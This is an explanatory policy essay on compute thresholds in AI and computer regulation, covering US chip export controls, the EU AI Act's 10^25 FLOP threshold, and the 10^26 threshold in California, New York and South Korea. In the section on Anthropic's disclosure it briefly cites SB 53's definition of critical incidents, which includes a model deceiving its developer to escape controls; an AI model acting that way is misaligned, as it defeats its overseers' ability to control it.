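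The Defense Department replied that computers changed too quickly, and had too many military uses, for anyone to list them all. That probably rules out a complete list, but it doesn't excuse omitting a general assessment of the security effects, and the department had not asked Congress to change the requirement. GAO found that nobody in government had properly checked whether the higher limits damaged American security, and that officials relied on the companies they regulated for information about what was available. Its findings don't show that the higher limits did any damage.

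### Clusters and a new measure

A limit on individual machines works poorly if buyers can connect smaller ones, which may each be far below the limit. By 1999 engineers had built clusters of ordinary computers that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the 28,000 limit that the president announced in 2000. GAO found that people in China and India had the skills to build such clusters, and one Indian center on the government's list of risky buyers advertised its own cluster design.

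However, clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. In a 2001 analysis, the Defense Department concluded that a cluster was not equivalent to a single high-performance computer, while the State Department thought clusters had made the limits impossible to enforce. Both views could be right, since some problems split easily among many computers and others need constant communication between processors.

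MTOPS also left out much of what made a single computer fast. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly data moved between the processor, memory and other parts. Two computers with the same rating could differ in real performance by a factor of two.

In 2006 the government and its Wassenaar partners replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops. (A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second.) For each processor, officials take the peak rate of calculations on 64-bit numbers, which scientific work often needs, and multiply it by a weight:

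adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × peak rate)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, equal to about 0.83 unweighted teraflops for a computer with vector processors and 2.5 for an ordinary one. The new measure was three times as strict for computers with vector processors, which officials cared about most.

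Officials set the 2006 limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops partly because Chinese clusters made of ordinary parts already provided that much computing power. They concentrated on high-end machines and accepted that they could no longer control the rest, including those clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised the limit from 29 to 70, which the member countries expected to be enough for a few years. The limit had grown about 31 percent a year since 2006, much more slowly than in the 1990s.

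### AI chips since October 2022

The 64-bit measure is a poor guide to AI, because developers mostly train and run models with shorter numbers, often 16 or 8 bits long. In October 2022 BIS introduced separate controls on chips for China. It multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. Chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so the multiplication puts them on the same scale. A chip needed a license if

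speed × bit length ≥ 4,800

and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip released in 2020, scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600. The second condition reflected the importance of clusters, since developers train large models on thousands of connected chips.

Nvidia soon sold China a version with slower links but the same processing speed. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so any data center chip that scored 4,800 needed a license. It also added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters:

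| Test for a data center chip | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 4,800 | Only with links of 600 gigabytes per second or more | Enough on its own |
| Score of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | No control | License required |
| Score of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or score of at least 1,600 with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | No control | License, or advance notice to BIS |

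BIS intended the density threshold to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If a manufacturer cut an A100 into three equal parts, each would score 1,664, but its density would still be about 6, so BIS would control it. Four equal parts would score 1,248 each and would not be controlled. Buyers can also connect less dense chips, but they need more chips and more electricity.

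The revision kept the main value of 4,800, added lower ones and changed what the rule measured. But the new measures did not cover memory speed, which matters a lot when people use a trained model. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored just under 2,400 but had very fast memory. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, citing the chip's memory and link speeds. That summer the government reversed course and agreed to grant licenses.

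In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell some more powerful chips to China individually, instead of normally refusing them. A chip qualified for individual review if it scored below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it reads and writes data) was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This includes Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, but not the newer Blackwell B200, which scores about 36,000. Sellers had to have the chips tested independently in the United States, and the total computing power they sold to China could not exceed half of what they sold to American customers. BIS kept the threshold at which a chip needs a license at 4,800 and loosened the policy by adding a second, higher threshold.

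### Keep pace or hold still

The United States raised its older computer limits so that the controls covered only machines well ahead of the ordinary market. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected that approach for advanced chips. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors but now needed as large a lead as possible. A fixed threshold suits that aim because it restricts China more tightly as chips improve. This tightening was intended, though in a banking rule it would be considered drift.

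Over time, a fixed threshold also covers more products that it wasn't meant to cover. By 2023, one of Nvidia's graphics cards for video games, the RTX 4090, scored above 4,800. BIS created a lighter process for chips that companies don't design or sell for data centers, but a fixed threshold will keep covering more consumer products.

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. He said they had cut the company's share of the Chinese market from about 95 percent to 50 percent and encouraged Chinese competitors. Trump administration officials who supported sales of weaker chips argued that these sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. About twenty former officials and security experts, including former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, replied in July that the H20 chip would greatly help China's most advanced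 AI work and that the government should block its sale.

The companies' argument about foreign competition is stronger than it was in the 1990s, because Huawei and other Chinese firms now make AI chips. The argument about dependence is weaker, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after Washington allowed it. Neither side's argument shows where the limit should be. Officials seem to have set the 21,000 limit to fit existing products, as they did with eight-processor computers in 2000. AMD's MI325X, which competes with the H200, scores about 20,900, just under the limit.

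BIS can change the chip thresholds by issuing a rule, without the 60-day wait that applies to computers. It can act even faster by writing to a single company, as it did with the H20. This speed helps BIS keep up with new products, but Congress gets no report on the security effects, and the public may learn of a restriction imposed by letter only when the company tells its investors.

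## The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act places extra safety duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change this threshold without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when technology has advanced enough to make that necessary. France, Microsoft and others have pressed for a change since early 2025, but the threshold was still 10^25 when the Commission began enforcing these rules in August 2026.

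### What happens above the line

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a model is classed as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities." A model is presumed to have these if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. By the usual approximation, a model with 100 billion parameters exceeds that threshold when trained on more than about 17 trillion tokens.

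Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it (including by simulating attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement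 Phase Begins* (2026).

*Article 52* of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company planning a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore can't wait until the run is over to report it.

When notifying the Commission, a provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a provider could reasonably cite poor results on standard tests. But this procedure suits a few unusual models. If dozens of ordinary models cross the threshold each year while trailing far behind the best ones, many providers could make the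 same argument, and the Commission would have to judge each case separately.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

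This power makes the threshold less rigid than the bank asset thresholds that Congress wrote into law. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP can still come under the stricter rules if it is unusually capable. However, the Commission has to notice such a model and justify applying the stricter rules to it, whereas the provider of a model above the threshold has to come forward and make its own case.

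### Where the number came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023. The Commission said at the time that the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that year, at about 5 × 10^25.

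The threshold was therefore just below the training compute of the two leading models. Lawmakers seem to have chosen it to separate those models from the rest, much as American officials set chip export limits to fit particular products. This makes the threshold weaker evidence that danger begins at 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission describes systemic risk under the Act as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time," or from other models with an equivalent impact. The threshold of 10^25 operations is therefore a fixed proxy for a category that changes as the most advanced models improve. The Federal Reserve's surcharge, which uses coefficients from 2015, has a similar mismatch.

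Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on which compute counts toward the total. Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, the total includes compute used for the main training run, for later fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. If the Commission narrowed that list, some models would fall below the threshold even if it stayed at 10^25.

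### How the Commission can change it

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware makes compute cheaper, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leaders.

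Recital 111 describes 10^25 as an "initial" threshold that the Commission should adjust over time. Thresholds should also be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* shows. The Commission therefore has a reason to examine how well compute predicts risk, as well as how many models the threshold covers. Under the recital, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, should also consult scientists, industry and civil society.

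The European Commission's *Article 97* contains the procedure for a delegated act:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Consult experts chosen by each member state | The Commission | No fixed period |
| Adopt the act and send it to Parliament and the Council together | The Commission | Immediately after adoption |
| Object, or let the act pass | Parliament or the Council | Three months |
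| Extend the period for objections | Parliament or the Council | Another three months |

Either Parliament or the Council can block the act alone, but neither can rewrite it. To block it, the EU treaties require a majority of all members of Parliament, including those who are absent, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. If neither institution reaches its required majority, the new threshold takes effect. The waiting period ends early if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

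The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also withdraw the power at any time, though a withdrawal doesn't undo acts already in force.

The procedure is easier than passing a law, but it is slow relative to the technology. The compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year in the main scenario of *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. At that rate, it rises 46 percent in three months and more than doubles in six. The threshold halves relative to the largest run in about five and a half months, compared with about 18 years for the $10,000 cash threshold.

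The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to review the threshold. The Commission "shall" amend it, but only "when necessary," and the Commission first decides whether a change is necessary. The Treasury missed an explicit deadline to review its cash threshold, so a duty without a deadline is unlikely to force a timely change.

### How many models the line will cover

About 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, according to Epoch AI data cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The paper forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

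Their method has three main steps. First, they project the total compute that the world will use for AI. One estimate puts its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while the record of 2017 to 2023 suggests 6.3-fold. They give the lower estimate three times as much weight:

0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

Next, they assume that training the models developers release will take 40 percent of this compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models for users and to experiments.

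Finally, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's records of 296 notable models. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute was used to train models within a factor of ten of the largest. They assume the largest run uses between 5 and 50 percent of each year's total, adjust that share for growing competition, and repeat the calculation with many combinations of assumptions to get a range of estimates.

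| Forecast | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning: above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning: above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Kumar and Manning: released each year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 6 | 14–16 | 35 |
| Epoch AI: above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning's low and high figures are the ends of a 90 percent range. Epoch AI's figures come from separate scenarios. Investment in the largest computing cluster levels off at about $30 billion in the low scenario and reaches about $1 trillion in the high one.

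These are not forecasts of how many models the AI Act will cover. Some developers will never offer their models in the EU, and the Act may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose models. Companies that modify another firm's model may become providers themselves, which could raise the total. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and Epoch AI treats the two as one model because it counts only new training runs. Both forecasts also rely on a dataset that misses many less prominent models, and this gap matters more as the training compute of leading models rises further above the threshold.

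Another weakness is that developers often don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Providers must notify the Commission of covered models, so it should know better than anyone else how many there are. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

### Over-inclusion or a real spread of capability?

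If the threshold is supposed to cover only the most advanced models, much of this growth comes from models it should exclude. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run, or about 60 from 2025 to 2028. Even if all 30 models above the threshold in April 2025 had also been that close when released, about 75 of the 165 covered models would never have been. This is a rough subtraction of medians, but it suggests that nearly half of the covered models would be well behind the leaders when released.

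A model doesn't become less dangerous because someone else has built a better one. Algorithms have improved, so a developer that uses 10^25 FLOP today can generally get a more capable model than it could have in 2023. If GPT-4 was capable enough in 2023 to justify extra testing, so are later models that can do more, however ordinary they have become. On this view, the forecast growth in the number of models above the threshold mostly reflects a real spread of capability, and a threshold that rose with the largest training runs would exempt models from supervision even though their abilities had stayed the same or improved.

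Lawmakers may have been too cautious about GPT-4, and several years of experience with models of its class could justify raising the threshold. That would be a new judgment about risk, like the one Congress made about regional banks in 2018. It would need evidence of what these models can do and what harm people have done with them, which growth in the number of models doesn't provide.

The Act's text gives some support to both views. Its definition of high-impact capabilities supports covering a group of models that changes as the leading models improve. But the Commission can also include models with an equivalent impact, and the listed risks, such as help with biological weapons, depend on what a model can do rather than on its rank. The case for extra duties is strongest for cheaper models that have gained a dangerous ability, and weakest for mediocre models trained with a lot of compute.

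The number of covered models also overstates the work involved, because a company with ten of them can reuse much of its testing and security. A draft of the code of practice let providers avoid repeating safety measures for a model derived from one they had already assessed, if the new model was no more capable and posed no new risks. The regulator's workload still grows, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators using a compute threshold must either handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

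### The campaign to raise it

The French government was among the first to press for a change. In a paper dated January 20, 2025, it asked the Commission to update the threshold and the other criteria for systemic risk by August 2, when the duties for model providers took effect. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) obtained the paper for MLex, a regulatory news service, and reported on it in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. Their article mentions no target figure, but France presumably wanted a higher threshold, since the request was part of its proposals for simplifying EU rules. France also has a leading AI developer, Mistral, which its economy ministry was trying to promote.

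That spring the Commission consulted the public on guidelines for model providers, and several respondents criticized its reliance on compute. The Business Software Alliance, a lobby group for software companies, objected to a "rigid" threshold that might misidentify which companies the law covered (BSA, 2025). Researchers at the German institute FIZ Karlsruhe said that training compute alone is a poor indicator of a model's risks or capabilities and that developers could get around the measure. Their criticism is a reason to use other evidence alongside compute, but it doesn't show that the threshold should be higher.

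*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked more specifically for a delegated act to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before August 2, 2025. According to the register entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), Microsoft's German subsidiary filed the paper and sent it to the economics ministry on June 23. Microsoft develops its own models and hosts other companies' models on its cloud service.

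The deadline was barely realistic. Only 40 days remained, less than half the normal period for objections, so Parliament and the Council would both have had to waive that period almost immediately. But it made sense to send the request to a German ministry, because Germany votes in the Council and the Commission consults experts from every member state.

Microsoft argued that the existing threshold covered less capable models than lawmakers had intended, and the model counts support this. In April 2025 only two publicly available models were above 10^26 FLOP, so the higher threshold would have reduced the number of covered models from about 30 to two. The Commission had also named two models in 2023, so by that measure Microsoft's proposal would have restored the threshold's original scope almost exactly.

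It would also have exempted models at least as capable as the two the Commission had in mind in 2023. The FDIC faced a similar choice between restoring the number of banks that its audit rules had once covered and restoring the share.

The effect wouldn't have lasted long, either. If the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets about 18 months of growth. The forecasts put roughly half as many models above 10^26 as above 10^25 by the end of 2028, a much smaller difference than in 2025.

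Microsoft's own paper contains a strong argument against simply raising the threshold. It warned that a compute threshold could miss large improvements that developers achieve with relatively little compute. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would make that problem worse. Microsoft preferred direct tests of capability and wanted providers to be able to choose them instead of the compute threshold. But it acknowledged that standard tests quickly become too easy and lack a common method, so relying on them alone would leave companies unsure of their legal position. Making the tests optional creates another problem, because companies would choose them mainly when they expected a better result.

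The company also wanted the Commission to stop counting compute used to generate artificial training data, partly because developers discard much of that data and can't easily separate the rest. It opposed adding a modifier's compute to that of the original model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and a small firm adds 0.2 × 10^24. The total is 1.01 × 10^25, so adding about 2 percent more compute could make the small firm the provider of a model with systemic risk. Microsoft warned that companies might avoid minor safety improvements to stay under the threshold.

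The objection to the example is fair, but some way of adding up compute is necessary. Otherwise a developer could stop just below the threshold and have another company finish the training, much as bank customers split their deposits before the Treasury required banks to add them up.

### No change by the start of enforcement

The Commission adopted its guidelines on July 18, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can use guidelines to explain how to count compute, but it needs a delegated act to change the threshold. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission planned to brief EU countries in September on updating the threshold. In October, the Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published six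 expert reports on classifying models, including one on training-compute thresholds.

In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, the Federation of German Industries asked for revised systemic-risk thresholds, among many other changes to EU technology law. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 experts and several governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. He reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the following months, and described a tension between keeping the law current and keeping it predictable for companies.

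Some delay in changing the threshold is reasonable because companies need predictability. Developers plan large training runs months in advance, and a provider that has just built a safety program for a covered model would gain little from an exemption a few weeks later. Waiting for better evidence also makes sense if the Commission doubts that compute alone is the right measure. But an announced schedule of reviews would give companies more certainty than an open-ended debate about whether the threshold will change.

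Parliament and the Council left the threshold unchanged when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and gave the AI Office more enforcement powers, but did not change Articles 51 or 52. It rewrote parts of Article 97 but kept the three-month period for objections and the Commission's power to change the threshold. The Commission's official text, consolidated on July 27, still gives 10^25 operations.

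The amending regulation was signed less than eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. Parliament and the Council can therefore revise the Act fairly quickly when enough governments and companies want the same change. They left the decision on the threshold to the Commission, which could have acted at any time since August 2024.

The European Commission also seems not to have used its power to designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk. Its July 31, 2026, announcement on the start of enforcement names no designated model and mentions no published list of models with systemic risk. The Scientific Panel had only recently held its first meeting, almost a year after the duties for model providers took effect.

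## The 10^26 threshold in US state law and South Korea

California, New York and South Korea set the threshold for their rules on the most powerful AI models at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The number comes from an American executive order of October 2023, when it was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and no known model had reached it. In December 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

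### From an executive order to state law

President Biden's order required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations." For models trained mainly on biological data, such as gene sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

The order told the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. These figures, including 10^26, applied only until the Secretary first defined those conditions. BIS proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that kept 10^26, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

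By then the number had spread to state legislatures, although the power to update it mostly had not.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 | The Commerce Secretary |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | More than 10^26, at a cost above $100 million | A state agency, with a board's approval |
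| California's SB 53 (signed September 2025) | More than 10^26 | The legislature, after yearly advice |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | More than 10^26 | The legislature |
| South Korea's decree (in force January 2026) | At least 10^26, plus other conditions | The president and cabinet |

SB 53 repeats the order's wording almost exactly. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AI law database AGORA). Developers of such models have a few basic duties, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have many more.

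New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with its own definition, which combined 10^26 "computational operations" with a cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027. The amendments gave oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but the compute figure is in the statute, so changing it requires new legislation.

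South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree, which the decree puts at 10^26 floating-point operations. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad, serious effects on people's safety or basic rights. When the act took effect, officials said no existing system met all the conditions. The cabinet can amend a decree without a vote in the National Assembly, so this is the easiest of the three current thresholds to change. Lowering it wouldn't necessarily bring in more systems, because they would still have to meet the other conditions.

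### What California gave up with SB 1047

SB 1047's compute threshold would have been much easier to keep current than SB 53's. The bill would have required California's Government Operations Agency to reset the threshold through regulation by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, with approval from a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency had done nothing, 10^26 would have stayed in force.

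The bill also indexed its dollar figures to California's consumer prices, though inflation was a less urgent problem than algorithmic progress. Inflation usually takes decades to halve a threshold's real value, while algorithmic progress can halve the compute needed for a given capability within months.

The cost test would also have shifted the effective compute threshold as the price of computing changed, and consumer prices don't track that change. Suppose a chip performs 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations cost about $143 million, and a model that crosses the compute threshold meets the cost test too. If the rental price falls to $1, the same training costs about $71 million, and a developer could use 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. Cheaper hardware would therefore have raised the effective threshold automatically, which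 would have protected small companies but exempted more capable models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on size and is harder to update.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions, which are meant to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development." A committee analysis for the California Assembly describes these recommendations as guidance to the legislature, which still decides whether to make changes. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published its first report.

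Even a prompt report would take a while to have any effect, because an ordinary California law passed in 2027 takes effect on January 1, 2028, unless two-thirds of both houses vote to pass it as an urgency measure. The $500 million revenue threshold is not indexed either, though the department must also review it.

The act requires the department to consider similar thresholds elsewhere, the views of interested groups, whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Most of these factors favor a plain compute threshold, but outside verification does not, because outsiders seem to have badly misjudged Anthropic's training compute.

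### A threshold that followed open models

The federal government briefly tried a threshold that could adjust itself. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Along with new chip controls, it required a license to export the weights of certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run a copy.)

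The rule did not apply to open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, or to closed models less powerful than the best open one. Requiring a license for a weaker model protects very little if a company in another country can download a better one for free. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever somebody published a stronger open model, without a new rule from BIS.

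This resembles the old practice of raising computer export limits as foreign buyers gained access to faster machines. Both are weak guides to danger. A developer anywhere could loosen the American control by publishing a powerful model, however harmful. That is tolerable in an export rule, which is meant to keep something scarce, but it would make little sense in SB 53, which is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous.

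BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so the rule was never really tested.

### Anthropic's disclosure

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, but on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026). He added that public estimates had typically been too high, and he attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

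*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from a score. SB 53 also counts that stage, so the models would still fall below the threshold under its count.

A commenter in the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, used more than 10^26 operations and that several models in the smaller Opus line used less. If he's right, California's law covers the company's strongest models but not some that would have led the field a few months earlier.

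Kaplan expects the gap to widen. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need a lot of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. But regulators can infer less about the resulting model from the size of one training run than they used to.

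Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, since the company believes it trains more efficiently. This makes the proposal more credible than a request to tighten rules only for competitors, though a large company can also absorb compliance costs more easily than a small one.

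He also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. A lower threshold might not have covered it either, because SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents," which generally involve death, injury, very large damage, or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

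### How fast the threshold loses reach

As with the cash threshold, the loss compounds. If algorithms improve by a factor r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / r^t after t years. The best-known recent estimate of r is about six. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) derived it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests).

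Benchmark results are hard to compare over time, because old benchmarks become too easy and early models fail new ones completely. Ho and colleagues therefore gave each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score on the same scale. They assumed that a model's result depends on the gap between the two scores, and chose the scores that best fit the data. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs.

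Next they related capability to training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes built with the same methods, and they had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The average was 0.168. They then found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among the leading models. With capability held constant, the compute required falls each year by a factor of

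e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

The same figures suggest that better algorithms produced a little over half of recent progress, because the leading models gained about 0.55 points a year in total. This fits reasonably well with Kaplan's account.

The estimate is uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. Each Llama family contains only four models. The first two families imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Across all three families, the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. When they followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave about threefold.

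| Yearly gain | Basis | Compute needed after one year | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | *International AI Safety Report* | 3.3 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 4× | Ho and colleagues, Llama 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 20 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 1.1 × 10^25 | 13 months |
| 20× | Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 5 × 10^24 | 9 months |

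The rates in the table vary widely, but their implications for a law vary much less. At every rate, the threshold loses nine-tenths of its reach within about two years. Since October 2023, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about 250-fold at the central rate and about 30-fold at the threefold rate.

Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, because their own training compute explains little of their capability. These models are among the most likely to fall below a compute threshold while performing like models well above it. Ho and colleagues also assumed that algorithmic improvements help equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. If so, the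 rate of algorithmic progress near 10^26 could be considerably higher than the average, and small developers would gain less than the table suggests.

Writing any of these rates into law as an automatic index would be unwise, because nobody publishes an agreed series for algorithmic efficiency. The Fed can index its bank surcharge to GDP because a statistical office measures GDP every quarter. After two years, a threshold adjusted using r = 4 would be more than twice as high as one adjusted using r = 6.

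### A frontier-level model below the line

Under SB 53, a company can have equally capable models on both sides of the threshold. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trained model A with 2 × 10^26 operations and later, with better algorithms, trained an equally capable model B with 6 × 10^25. The company is a "large frontier developer" because of A and its revenue, but most of the duties apply to its frontier models, and B isn't one.

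| Duty under SB 53 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | Required | Not required |
| Publish a transparency report before or at release, with summaries of risk assessments | Required | Not required |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Required | Not required |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | Required | Encouraged |
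| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Required | Not required |

The gap extends to the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only risks from frontier models. If B helped someone build a biological weapon, the result would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many people the weapon killed. Other laws might still apply.

The company can voluntarily include B in its framework, and many developers already publish safety reports for models of all sizes. But if it includes B, a false statement about whether it followed the framework for B might break the law, which gives the company a small legal reason to leave B out.

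Whether SB 53 covers B also depends on how the company made it. If the company had started with A and trained it further, SB 53 would count A's compute as well as the new training, and B would be covered. If it built B from scratch, or trained it to imitate A, only B's own training clearly counts. A developer can therefore have different legal duties for two models with the same abilities, depending on how it made them.

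These rules don't cover a developer that trains only models like B. A developer that trained a model above the threshold years ago would still be a frontier developer, but it might have no current model to report on. If Kaplan is right about future training runs, a leading company could be in either position without trying to avoid the law.

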